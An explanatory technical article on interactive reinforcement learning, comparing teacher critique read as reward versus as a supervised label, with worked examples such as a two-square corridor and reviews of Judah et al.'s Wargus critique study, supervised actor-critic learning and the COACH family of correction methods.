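# Teacher critique of individual actions as supervised labels in interactive reinforcement learning

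## Critique read as a label and critique read as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which actions to take. It usually learns from a numerical reward that a programmer defined beforehand. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a person who watches the agent and responds to what it does by pressing a key, speaking or taking over the controls. This is useful when nobody can write down a good reward, or when trial and error would be too dangerous or expensive. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should not learn to drive by crashing into road barriers. The designer still has to decide how the learning algorithm should treat a key press. The algorithm could treat it as a reward, which the agent tries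 to collect as often as possible, or as a label, which is evidence about which action is right in that situation.

The notation comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the agent is in a state s (a robot's position, say) and takes an action a. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a), which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π, where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later reward counts: a reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as the same reward now. The discounted rewards from some moment onward add up to the return,

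r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0 only the reward for the current step matters, and researchers call such an agent myopic. With γ close to 1 the agent will accept a loss now for a gain much later. Many tasks are episodic, meaning that they end when the agent reaches a certain state, such as a goal, and no further reward follows.

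The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

Here the sum runs over the possible next states, and V^π(s′) is the expected return from s′ onward. An agent that knows Q for the best policy can pick the action with the highest Q in every state. Q includes expected later rewards, so an action with a poor immediate reward can still have the highest Q.

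Behaviour cloning uses no reward. A teacher performs the task, the agent records pairs (s, a*) of states and the teacher's actions, and a supervised learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts a* from s, as an image classifier learns to predict categories from labelled photographs. The algorithm typically chooses the policy π that maximizes the sum of log π(a* | s) over the recorded pairs. The agent need not act while it trains, but the errors of a cloned policy can compound once it reaches states that the teacher never visited.

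### Three things to say about one action

A teacher can comment on single actions in roughly three ways. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) distinguish two of them, evaluative and corrective feedback, and complain that other authors call both "feedback".

In evaluative feedback, or critique, a teacher marks an agent's action as good or bad. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that the trainer only has to judge the behaviour accurately and need not be able to perform the task. How much the agent learns from a mark depends on whether it is good or bad. If exactly one of four actions is right, "good" identifies it, while "bad" leaves three candidates.

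With a corrective action, the teacher identifies the right action even when the agent chose a wrong one. The result is a pair (s, a*) like those used in behaviour cloning, except that the agent's actions, not the teacher's, led to the state. But the teacher has to know the right action. Knox and Stone note that trainers will sometimes see that an agent has done badly without being able to say why, and that some machines, such as a helicopter or a robot with dozens of joints, are too hard for most people to operate.

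A directional correction, "more" or "less", suits actions on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle. If the agent steers 12 degrees when the right angle was 9.5, "bad" rules out only one of infinitely many values, while "less" rules out 12 and everything above it. Most people watching could tell the agent to steer less, but an exact correction requires a teacher who knows the right angle. Najar and Chetouani place the forerunners of this idea under corrective feedback. One is the "advice-operator" of Argall and colleagues, a numerical adjustment that the teacher picks from a menu and applies to a stretch of recorded behaviour. It later inspired a stand-alone learning method by Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar. A directional correction is still an incomplete target, because someone has to decide how far "less" should move the angle.

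### The two readings

Suppose the teacher marks good actions +1 and bad actions −1. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues formalized how two kinds of learner would use these marks.

Under the reward reading, the agent treats the mark f as an ordinary reward. The value of an action is f plus the discounted sum of the marks the agent can expect afterwards if it acts optimally. The agent picks the action with the highest value, so it will accept a bad mark now if it expects enough good marks to follow.

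Under the label reading, the mark is evidence about a target policy π*, the behaviour that the teacher has in mind. The agent begins with some prior belief about π* and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

The product is taken over all the marks so far. In the simplest version, the teacher gives +1 when the action matches π* and −1 when it does not. The agent then takes the action that π* most probably prescribes. It does not sum the marks over time, so a good mark in one state cannot offset a bad one in another. Once the policy agrees with a label, more "good" marks for the same step may make the agent more certain, but they give it no reason to return to that step to collect another.

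The two readings often agree. Ho and colleagues give the example of a learner pressing a particular lever once, where the result doesn't show whether the learner was after the reward or had understood the hint. The readings also agree about which action to prefer when the discount factor γ is 0, since the agent then counts only the current mark. Knox and Stone built their TAMER system (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this point. TAMER fits a model of the trainer's signal by supervised learning and takes whichever action the model rates highest. They argued that a trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the key, so the agent doesn't need to work them out again, and they called the signal "a direct label on recent state-action pairs". Zhang and colleagues nonetheless classify TAMER as reward shaping, because its model predicts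 a number. For this section, TAMER belongs with the labels because the agent doesn't sum that number over time.

Reading critique as a reward is more familiar today because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to fine-tune language models. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers train a reward model on human responses, usually choices between two outputs, and then train the policy to maximize the discounted reward the model predicts.

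Knox and Stone (2014) observe in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that a summed reward can describe a goal without describing the route, which is a good argument for having the agent look ahead. A reward of 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step is enough to define many tasks. An agent that plans with such a reward may find a shorter path than the trainer knew of, and it can look for another path if the usual one is blocked. A myopic agent (γ = 0) learns only which action the trainer likes in each state, so the trainer has to micromanage it. However, the designer's problem is easier, because learning a value function with γ = 0 reduces to supervised learning, which has more mature tools.

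### A corridor with two squares

A small example shows how much the two readings can differ. An agent is in a corridor with two squares, Near and Far. Near is next to a door, and Far is behind Near. The agent's goal is to go through the door, which ends the episode. In each square the agent can step forward or backward, but a backward step in Far hits a wall and leaves the agent where it is. The teacher gives +1 for every forward step and no feedback for backward steps, which a reward-maximizing algorithm treats as a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

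An agent that starts in Far and goes straight through the door earns

1 + 0.9 = 1.9

An agent that steps forward to Near, back to Far, forward again and so on forever earns +1 on every other step:

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

So an agent that treats the critique as a reward prefers the loop. In Near, going forward is worth 1 and ends the episode. Going backward gives no immediate reward but returns the agent to Far, where it can expect 5.26 more, so that move is worth 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74. The agent therefore turns back one step from the door. The algorithm is working correctly, because looping is the best way to collect these marks.

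If the agent reads critique as a label, it adds up no rewards. Two squares with two actions each allow four policies. A "good" for the forward step in Far rules out two of them, and a "good" for the forward step in Near rules out one more. The remaining policy is to go forward in both squares, which takes the agent through the door.

By the same arithmetic, looping gives a higher return than leaving only when γ is above about 0.62, and a more short-sighted agent goes straight to the door. A larger reward for the last step also prevents looping, but it has to exceed 4.74 when γ = 0.9 and be about 50 when γ = 0.99. With γ = 1, no finite reward is large enough. Knox and Stone show that this is true of every episodic task that contains a loop with a net positive reward, and they call it the positive circuits problem. A deadline does not reliably prevent looping. If the corridor closes after four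 steps, the agent does best to go forward, back, forward and then out, for a return of about 2.54.

Now let the teacher also give −1 for each backward step. Each trip round the loop brings +1 and then, one step later, −1, so the loop is worth

(1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.53

This is well below 1.9, so the agent also reaches the goal when critique is read as a reward, but only if the punishment is stronger than about −0.71 per backward step. At −0.5, the loop is worth about 2.89 and the agent goes back to pacing. A teacher whose marks count as rewards therefore has to set the relative sizes of praise and blame correctly for a discount factor the teacher probably does not know, whereas labels need only the right sign.

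The designer can also change the task so that going through the door puts the agent back in Far instead of ending the episode. Walking forward then earns +1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so looping no longer gives a higher return. Knox and Stone recommend continuing tasks like this for agents that learn from human reward with a high γ.

Teachers often seem to reward progress more than they punish retreat. In two earlier experiments that Knox and Stone re-examined, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, including several whose agents were performing very badly. Ho and colleagues describe a dog that gets a biscuit for each step towards the house, and so has a reason to keep walking away and back instead of going in. When they asked people to train virtual dogs, 36 of 39 gave feedback that contained at least one such profitable loop. These were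 small tasks on a screen, so the exact proportions may not carry over to other settings.

### When the labels are poor

The corridor flatters the label reading, because the teacher marked the right action in every state and marked it correctly.

A teacher may label only some actions. Suppose the teacher praises only the last step, from Near through the door. A reward-maximizing agent can still learn to leave from Far, because going straight to the door is worth 0.9 and looping is worth nothing. An agent that reads the praise as a label learns what to do in Near but not in Far, so two of the four policies are still possible. Ho and colleagues draw the same contrast in their own task, where a teacher who marks only arrivals at the goal and steps into the garden gives a label-reading learner too little information. A silent trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention, and because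 of the second possibility, TAMER makes no update when no signal arrives.

Labels may be inconsistent because a teacher makes a mistake, two teachers disagree, or one teacher applies a standard that does not single out one action. Of the 39 dog trainers, 16 were in a group that tended to reward any step that stayed on the path, even a step away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" before teaching the whole route. In the corridor, such a teacher would mark both forward and backward "good". The label reading then has no basis for choosing between them, and the reward reading does no better, since wandering forever is now worth 10.

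Labels may also be concentrated on a few states. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Saunders and others in which a person watches an agent in training and steps in only to block catastrophic actions. The blocked actions can train a classifier that recognizes and stops similar ones later. All of these labels come from moments just before a disaster, so they contain very little information about how to do the task in the many other states.

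## Learning from actions marked good or bad

Even a "good" mark identifies only one right action, and a state may have several. A designer who uses good and bad marks as labels must therefore decide what the agent should infer about the actions the teacher left unmarked.

### Critique of a robot's own runs

In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007) used a teacher's critique to improve a policy that a robot had learned from demonstrations. The simulated robot had to intercept a ball. It chose its actions with a one-nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the stored state closest to the current one and copies the action recorded there. The teacher watched the robot's attempts and critiqued them. The rule took account of these critiques as well as the demonstrations, so a critique could change which example the robot copied. Their later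 paper, *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice* (2009), named the method Binary Critiquing and described the teacher's signal as a yes-or-no flag on the stretches where the robot did badly.

The argument for the method is that people judge performances better than they judge algorithms. The teacher only has to say which part of a run went wrong, not guess what feedback would move the algorithm in the right direction. With critique, the robot succeeded more often and intercepted the ball more efficiently, and according to the 2009 account it came to outperform its teacher on both measures. This is possible because a teacher can critique a task without performing it well. But a one-nearest-neighbour policy can only copy actions it has already stored. If the demonstrations contain no suitable action for some state, marking an action bad there can only make the robot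 switch to another unsuitable one.

### Practice and critique

In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) put the marks into the training loss instead, and also let the agent practise. They point out that Argall's robots did not practise autonomously or learn from end-users, who don't know how the agent works internally.

The system alternates between two stages. In the critique stage, the user watches a recording of the current policy, scrolls back and forth through it, and marks any available action in any state as good or bad. In the practice stage, the agent attempts the task alone and collects ordinary reward from the environment, while still taking the critique into account. Because the user can mark actions that the agent never took, a "good" label sometimes serves as a correction.

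For each state sᵢ that the user comments on, the system stores c⁺ᵢ, the set of actions marked good, and c⁻ᵢ, the set marked bad:

C = {(s₁, c⁺₁, c⁻₁), …, (s_M, c⁺_M, c⁻_M)}

For any state, the set of actions marked good or the set marked bad may be empty, and for many states in a recording both are. Each critique stage adds new marks to the old ones. The policy computes a score for each action as a weighted sum of hand-written features of the state and action, and π(a | s) is proportional to the exponential of that score. Learning adjusts the weights, which Judah and colleagues write as θ.

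### Any-label learning

Judah and colleagues assume that in every state s the user has in mind a set O(s) of acceptable actions, all equally good and all better than any action outside the set. Different users may have different sets, and one user's set may change over time. The sets need not match the truly optimal actions, but they must be close enough to be worth learning from.

If the user wrote out O(s) in full for each state, the agent could look for the policy that maximizes

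∏ π(O(sᵢ) | sᵢ), where π(O | s) is the sum of π(a | s) over the actions in O

This is any-label learning, in which the policy has to put its probability on the set of acceptable actions but can divide it among them in any way. Suppose four actions have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second and third are acceptable. The total probability of the acceptable actions, π(O | s), is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the second action had a probability of 0.5 and the third had zero. Judah and colleagues distinguish this from multi-label learning, in which a classifier must output every correct label and no others, as when software tags a photograph with everything in it. They also distinguish it from the problem in which only one label in the set is true and the learner doesn't know which.

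Real users do not write out O(s). They are more likely to mark the agent's action bad and perhaps mark one alternative good. Treating c⁺ as the whole of O(s) creates learning problems that are harder than the task. Suppose the policy's features are identical in two situations, and attacking enemy A and attacking enemy B are equally good in both. The user marks A good the first time and B good the second. With the full set {A, B}, any policy that always attacks one or the other has a likelihood of 1. With c⁺ as the full set, a policy that attacks A with probability p and B otherwise has a likelihood of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The likelihood is zero for a policy that always attacks A, although the user would have no complaint about such a policy. The agent would try to match an even split that the user never required, or search for an irrelevant difference between the two situations.

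The same concern has come up with corrections to continuous actions. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes a way to infer a set of acceptable actions from each correction.

### From marks to a loss

The solution is to treat O(s) as unknown and to work out how probable each action is to belong to it, given the marks. Judah and colleagues call this a user model. It has three parameters:

- an action marked good belongs to O(s) with probability 1 − ε⁺, where ε⁺ is the error rate for good marks
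- an action marked bad belongs to O(s) with probability ε⁻, the error rate for bad marks
- an unmarked action belongs to O(s) with probability δ

The agent then maximizes the likelihood it would expect, on average, over all the sets the user might have had in mind. Computing that average directly looks hopeless, because n actions form 2ⁿ possible sets, which is 1,024 sets for ten actions. However, π(O | s) is a sum over the actions in O, so each action adds π(a | s) whenever it belongs to the set and nothing when it doesn't. Its average contribution is therefore π(a | s) times its probability of belonging. Adding these up gives

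(1 − ε⁺) π(c⁺) + ε⁻ π(c⁻) + δ [1 − π(c⁺) − π(c⁻)]

where π(c⁺) is the policy's total probability on actions marked good, π(c⁻) is its total on actions marked bad, and the last bracket is whatever remains for the unmarked actions. Collecting terms, taking the logarithm and summing over states gives the loss that Judah and colleagues state as a theorem:

L = − Σ log [δ + (1 − ε⁺ − δ) π(c⁺) + (ε⁻ − δ) π(c⁻)]

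The user model also assumes that actions belong to O(s) independently of one another, but the derivation does not use this assumption, because the average of a sum depends only on the average of each term. It does require independence between states, which allows the loss to be written as a sum with one term per state.

Take the four actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 again. The user marks the first bad and the second good, there is no noise, and δ = 0.5. The bracket is

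0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45

Listing the possible sets of acceptable actions gives the same number. The second action is certainly acceptable, the first certainly isn't, and each of the other two has an equal chance of being acceptable or not. There are therefore four equally likely sets. The policy's probabilities of choosing an action in each set are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.45. Moving all of the first action's probability to the third, which is unmarked, would raise the bracket to 0.65. Moving it to the second would raise the bracket to 0.85, so the loss favours actions the user has approved over those the user has merely not rejected.

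A single training step shows how this loss differs from the shortcut. Suppose the agent could adjust each action's score separately. Under this loss, the step would change the four scores in the proportions −0.40, +0.37, +0.02 and +0.01. The score of the action marked bad goes down, the score of the one marked good goes up, and the scores of the unmarked ones hardly change. If c⁺ stood for the whole of O(s), as in the shortcut, the proportions would be −0.4, +0.7, −0.2 and −0.1. Training would then lower the third action's score half as much as that of the action marked bad, although the user had not judged the third action.

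In their experiments Judah and colleagues set both error rates to zero and δ to 0.5. The loss then simplifies to

L = − Σ log [1 + π(c⁺) − π(c⁻)] + a constant

(The paper prints this special case without its minus sign, which would train the agent to do the opposite of what the user wanted. The theorem above it has the sign right.)

The parameter δ controls how much the agent infers from a good mark. At δ = 0 with no noise, the bracket equals π(c⁺), so the loss is the same as the shortcut. This loss is infinite whenever c⁺ is empty, whatever the policy does, because it takes the logarithm of zero. At δ = 1, every unmarked action counts as acceptable, and good marks have no effect. Intermediate values can reflect knowledge of the domain, such as how many good options a typical state offers. A δ of 0.5 means expecting about half of the unmarked actions to be acceptable, which seems high for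 a task in which five of the ten actions are attacks on the agent's own side.

When the user gives only a bad mark, and makes no mistakes, the bracket is δ[1 − π(c⁻)]. Since δ is a constant factor, its value doesn't matter, and the agent learns to avoid the marked action. A training step raises the scores of the other actions in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them gains most, even if it is also bad. The user may therefore have to give several bad marks before the agent reaches an action the user likes.

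Learning from negative marks alone remained a research problem much later. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) extends a family of methods that had only raised the probability of good examples, so that training also works when one kind of feedback is missing. *NFT* (2025) describes a way to train language models by supervised learning on wrong answers to mathematics problems. It treats the old model as a mixture of a policy π⁺ for right answers and a policy π⁻ for wrong ones:

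r π⁺ + (1 − r) π⁻ = π_old

Here r is the share of the old model's answers that are right. Since r and π_old are known or can be estimated, we can write π⁻ in terms of π⁺. Fitting π⁻ to the wrong answers then lowers π⁺ on those answers. Each label here covers a whole answer, whereas Judah's users marked one action at a time.

The two error rates limit the damage from mistaken marks. If both are zero and the policy is certain to take an action marked bad, the bracketed term is zero and the loss is infinite, so one mistaken mark can outweigh any number of correct ones. If both are 0.1, the bracketed term stays between 0.1 and 0.9, and each state adds at most about 2.3 to the loss. Judah and colleagues did not use this protection in their experiments, although their users were beginners.

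### Adding practice

The critique loss says nothing about states that the user never discussed, and it can't correct a user who is wrong about the game. For both purposes the agent has the reward from its own practice. Judah and colleagues combine the two sources in a single objective:

J(θ) = λ U(θ) − (1 − λ) L(θ)

U(θ) is an estimate of the expected return of the policy with weights θ, and λ is between 0 and 1. The agent does pure reinforcement learning when λ = 1 and pure supervised learning from the marks when λ = 0.

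To estimate U for a new policy, the system reuses recordings made by earlier ones. Each practice stage added ten of these recordings, or trajectories. The current policy generated about four in five, and a deliberately more random version of it generated the rest. The system gives each trajectory a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Both probabilities contain the same unknown chances of the environment moving from state to state, so these cancel and only the two policies' action probabilities remain. The estimate is the weighted average return:

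U(θ) = Σ wⱼRⱼ / Σ wⱼ

For example, suppose the old policy chose the two actions in a winning trajectory with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and the new policy would choose them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. The trajectory's weight is (0.8 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.4) = 2.4. If it returned 100 and a losing trajectory with a weight of 0.3 returned −50, the estimate is (240 − 15)/2.7 ≈ 83. This is higher than the plain average of 25 because the new policy is much more likely to repeat the win.

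Judah and colleagues mistakenly call this estimate unbiased. Dividing by the number of trajectories would give an unbiased estimate, but in this example that estimate would be 112.5, higher than any return the agent has seen. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the observed range. Peshkin and Shelton (2002), whom Judah and colleagues cite for the technique, say in *Learning from Scarce Experience* that it lowers variance but adds some bias. Shelton found in *Policy Improvement for POMDPs Using Normalized Importance Sampling* that the bias often doesn't matter when comparing two policies, which is mostly what an optimizer does. A more serious weakness is that the weights multiply over the length of a trajectory. A policy that makes each of 50 recorded choices 20 per cent more likely gives that trajectory a weight of about 9,100, so a single lucky recording can determine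 the estimate.

A fixed λ won't keep U and L in balance, because U is an average of returns, while L is a sum that grows with every state the user marks. A value that balances them in the first session will lean further towards the critique by the third. Judah and colleagues found that the best value varied widely with the user, the domain and the quality of the data, so they had the system try 11 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. For each one, it optimized J, ran the resulting policy several times in the game and recorded its average return. It kept the policy with the highest average. The final choice therefore depends on the environment's reward, even when the chosen policy was learned mostly from labels. If users give poor critique, a λ near 1 should do best, and the agent will mostly disregard their labels.

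Later work on language-model agents more often uses a fixed weight. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) adds judgments of single actions to an outcome reward at a weight of 0.5. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) keeps expert-approved turns as imitation targets, at one-tenth the weight of corrected turns.

### Shifting from teacher to reward on a schedule

Judah and colleagues compare their objective with supervised actor-critic learning, in which the balance between teacher and reward changes automatically during training. In an actor-critic agent, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the expected return from each state. After each step, the critic computes a temporal-difference error d, which is positive when the outcome was better than expected and negative when it was worse. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, added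 a supervisor that supplies its own corrective action at every step. Judah's users mostly marked actions as good or bad instead, but both methods must weigh a teacher against a reward.

The actor proposes an action a_A, a noisy copy of it a_E allows for exploration, and the supervisor proposes a_S. In the version that Rosenstein and Barto (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, present most clearly, the agent executes the blend k·a_E + (1 − k)·a_S, and training moves the actor's output in proportion to

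k·d·(a_E − a_A) + (1 − k)(a_S − a_A)

The first term moves the actor towards an exploratory action that turned out well, or away from one that turned out badly. The second moves it towards the supervisor's action. If the actor would steer at 10 degrees, the exploratory action is 12, the supervisor steers at 4, and d = 1, then with k = 0.25 the sum is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, which moves the actor towards the supervisor's action. With k = 0.75 the two terms cancel, and with k = 1 the supervisor has no influence.

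In two earlier designs, d also multiplied the supervisor's term. Rosenstein and Barto object that the agent then stops learning from its supervisor whenever d is small. Early in training, the agent may move away from the supervisor's action, because the critic's estimates are still poor and d can have the wrong sign.

Their schedule raises k in each region of the state space as the agent visits it more often, so the supervisor starts with full control there and gradually gives it up. If the agent stops visiting a region, k slowly falls again. In one test, a simple controller that steered a simulated ship straight at its goal and ignored the current took 1,111 seconds, against a theoretical best of 536.6. The learning agent reached the goal from the first trial, improved quickly over about 100 trials, and then slowly approached the best route. An alternative gave the supervisor full control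 for 1,000 trials and reinforcement learning full control afterwards. It appeared to reach better results once it started learning from reward, but it collected less total reward because it didn't improve during the first 1,000 trials.

Rosenstein and Barto also had a person act as the supervisor, using a mouse to guide a simulated robot arm that inserted pegs into slots. After five to ten trials, the actor could propose movements itself. It had no information about which slot the person wanted, so it sometimes moved toward the wrong one, but a brief correction redirected it.

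A visit count measures how familiar a state is, but not whether the supervisor's advice there was good or whether the actor has learned from it. On a real robot arm with seven joints, the 2004 system cut the effort of a movement by about 20 per cent within 120 trials, but it did worse than the supervisor alone during the first 10 to 20. The schedule had begun to blend in commands from an actor that had not yet learned to move, which slowed the arm while it was lifting against gravity. Rosenstein and Barto also report the opposite problem, that a supervisor's input can quickly undo what the agent has learned from reward.

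Judah tests 11 values instead of guessing when to trust which source, but each candidate policy has to run in the environment. Five runs of each would total 55, nearly half of all the trials the real arm had. That many extra runs are more practical in a game.

### Replaying four users' critiques

The game was Wargus, a real-time strategy game in which armies move and fight without taking turns. The agent controlled five close-range units against five run by the game's built-in AI. Every 20 game cycles, it chose which of the ten units on the map, friend or foe, each of its units would attack. All five of its units shared one policy with 27 hand-written features, such as the target's health and how many friendly units were already attacking it. The reward was positive for inflicting damage and negative for taking it, with a bonus for each kill and a penalty for each loss. Judah and colleagues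 let users pause and scroll because fights like this move too fast for a person to demonstrate good play or respond as it happens.

In their first experiment, they replayed marks that people had given earlier in the user study. On each of two maps they took the best and the worst performer among those who had trained the combined system. They gave the learner a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each person's marks and let it practise for 100 episodes. The scores, averaged over five runs, are the hit points that the winning side had left, with a minus sign if the agent lost. With all the marks, and with none, they were:

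| Source of labels | Map | Labels | Score with no practice | Score after 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 4 | 1 | 33 | 160.0 | 161.2 |
| User 3 | 1 | 115 | −96.0 | 92.6 |
| None | 1 | 0 | −230.9 | −79.2 |
| User 1 | 2 | 36 | 21.0 | 87.6 |
| User 2 | 2 | 91 | 64.0 | 118.8 |
| None | 2 | 0 | −210.9 | −33.7 |

The policy trained on User 4's 33 labels won comfortably without any practice, and practice barely improved it. User 3 gave more than three times as many labels on the same map, but the policy trained on them alone lost, though by less than an untrained agent. It was still losing after 10 practice episodes, at −93, and was winning after 20, at 65.9. User 3's labels therefore gave practice a far better starting point, even though they weren't enough to win the battle on their own.

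Pure reinforcement learning did not catch up even when Judah and colleagues ran it for 500 episodes, five times as long. It reached −7.4 on Map 1 and about 12 on Map 2, which is a narrow win.

More marks usually helped, and after practice all four users' agents were winning with three quarters of the marks or fewer. In one exception that Judah and colleagues discuss, going from half to three quarters of User 3's marks lowered the score from −86 to −130 with no practice, and the score stayed lower through the first 10 episodes of practice. They suggest that the extra quarter contained mistakes, which dominated until there was enough practice to outweigh them. This is roughly what one would expect from the loss function with the error rates set to zero, as they were here.

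In a less favourable case that the paper doesn't discuss, the agent had only the first quarter of User 2's marks, about 23 labels. It reached −83.0 after 100 episodes, while pure reinforcement learning on the same map reached −33.7. Trying λ = 1 switches the labels off, but this may not prevent the problem, because earlier policies shaped by the labels generated the practice data, and the agent still lacks the experience it would have had without labels.

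The effect of practice may also look somewhat larger than it was, because each score is for the best policy found up to that point, and the best score tends to rise with more attempts. Judah and colleagues report that they reach the same conclusions using the latest policy instead.

### Ten people and two systems

For the user study itself, Judah and colleagues recruited ten people who had never seen the system, six of them with a background in computer science. Each person trained one agent from labels alone on one map, and another with the combined system on the other map. Sessions lasted 30 minutes for labels alone and 60 minutes for the combined system, which stopped for practice periods of 3 to 7 minutes. The longer session was meant to give users time for about the same amount of critique in both. The pooled results count how many of the ten users reached each score:

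| Score reached | Labels alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 9 | 6 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

Within an hour, nearly every user beat the result of 500 episodes of pure reinforcement learning. More surprisingly, the system that learned from labels alone did slightly better, despite having less information. Judah and colleagues write that more users reached performance levels of both 50 and 100 with this system, but their pooled figures show a tie at 100.

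The gap at 50 is doubtful too. The pooled column shows six of ten users reaching 50 with the combined system, but the separate results for each map add up to eight, with two of four on Map 1 and all six on Map 2. The text supports the separate results, since it states that everyone on Map 2 reached 50 with either system. If eight is correct, the two systems differ by one person at 50 and by two people at 80. Six people used the combined system on Map 2, where reaching 50 was easier, and only four used labels alone there, so this imbalance probably helped the combined system if it helped either. With ten people, the safest reading is that adding practice brought no visible benefit in this study, although it had clearly helped in the replays.

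Judah and colleagues offer several explanations, based on questionnaires and on watching the users. With labels alone, people saw the effect of their marks almost at once, and most gave nearly twice as many as they gave to the combined system, so the longer session did not equalize the amount of critique. Users of the combined system had to sit through the practice periods, and some of the resulting policies were poor and seemed not to reflect what the users had just taught. This frustrated them and probably made their later critique worse. The practice periods were also too short to make up for the missing labels. Outside a study, a user could leave the agent to practise and check on it from time to time, and Judah and colleagues proposed testing this next.

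Their observation about frustration fits design advice in slides by Feigh (2018), which includes complying with instructions immediately and allowing richer instructions than good or bad. An agent that trains on labels alone can comply immediately fairly easily. A system that chooses λ based on results will sometimes select a policy that scores well but does not follow the user's latest mark, and a user who sees that happen has little reason to keep marking carefully.

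## Learning from corrected actions

The agent can't train on a directional correction until the designer has decided how far it should move the action.

### From a direction to a target

COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), the stand-alone method by Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar, turns a directional correction into a target by adding a fixed step. For each dimension of the action, such as steering or braking, the teacher sends h = +1 for "more" or h = −1 for "less". Silence counts as h = 0. The designer chooses a step size e, and the agent trains its policy towards

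a + h·e

where a is the action it took. If a car steers at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 and e is 0.3, "more" gives a target of 0.5.

A large step overshoots when the policy is nearly right, and a small one makes the teacher repeat the same correction many times. COACH therefore varies how strongly the policy responds. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, explain that it fits a second model, H(s), which predicts the teacher's correction in state s from past corrections. The policy and H are both weighted sums of hand-designed features f(s). After a correction, their weights change by

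- β(h − H(s))·f(s) for the model of the teacher
- (|H(s)| + c)·h·e·f(s) for the policy

Here β is a learning rate and c is a small constant that keeps the steps from shrinking to zero. Repeated corrections in one direction bring H close to +1 or −1, so the policy takes larger steps. Alternating corrections keep H near zero, so the steps stay small when the action is probably close to the right value. Suppose a state has one feature, equal to 1, and β = 0.2. Ten corrections in the same direction bring |H| to 0.89. If the corrections alternate, |H| settles at about 0.11, and the steps are about one-eighth as large, ignoring c. But |H| is only 0.2 after the first correction, so the steps are also small at the start, when the policy has furthest to go. Wout and colleagues saw COACH start slowly on a pole-balancing task and thought this was the likely reason.

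### Neural networks and stored corrections

Hand-designed features become impractical when the state is a camera image. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) introduced D-COACH, which replaces them with a neural network. D-COACH also replaces H with a replay buffer, which stores recent states with their labels a + h·e. After each correction, the agent trains on the new label and then on a random batch from the buffer. It also trains on further batches at regular intervals. The buffer lets the agent use each correction more than once, which helps because teachers give corrections only occasionally.

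In tests with a simulated teacher, having a buffer mattered more than the teacher's accuracy. Agents with a buffer learned more from corrections that were wrong 20 per cent of the time than agents without one did from perfect corrections.

Ten people also taught agents to balance a pole and to drive in a racing game, after about five minutes of practice in each. In both tasks, the agents learned much faster than DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. An experienced teacher needed about 75 minutes to train a racing policy that scored 903 on average, where 900 counts as solving the game. For comparison, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues list reinforcement learning results ranging from 343 to 906. They also trained a small real robot car to stay in its lane using camera images.

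These results depended on image-processing layers that had already trained on recorded images before the teaching began, although Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019) later removed this stage in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*. The results also depended on knowledge that the designers built into the teacher's key presses. In the racing game, a human teacher's "left" also reduced the acceleration, because the designers knew that a turning car should slow down.

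### Correcting the state instead of the action

The teacher still has to know which way the action should change. If the actions are commands to a robot arm's joints, few people could say which joint to turn to move the hand left. In *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space*, Jauhri, Celemin and Kober (2020) let the teacher correct the state instead, for example by asking for the hand to be further left. The desired next state is s + h·e, where s is the current state, h is the direction of the correction and e is its size. The agent then has to find an action that leads there.

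TIPS (Teaching Imitative Policies in State-space) first tries random actions and trains a forward model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. When the teacher gives a correction, the agent samples up to 1,000 possible actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the desired state. The agent uses this action as the label and executes it at once, so the teacher can immediately give the next correction.

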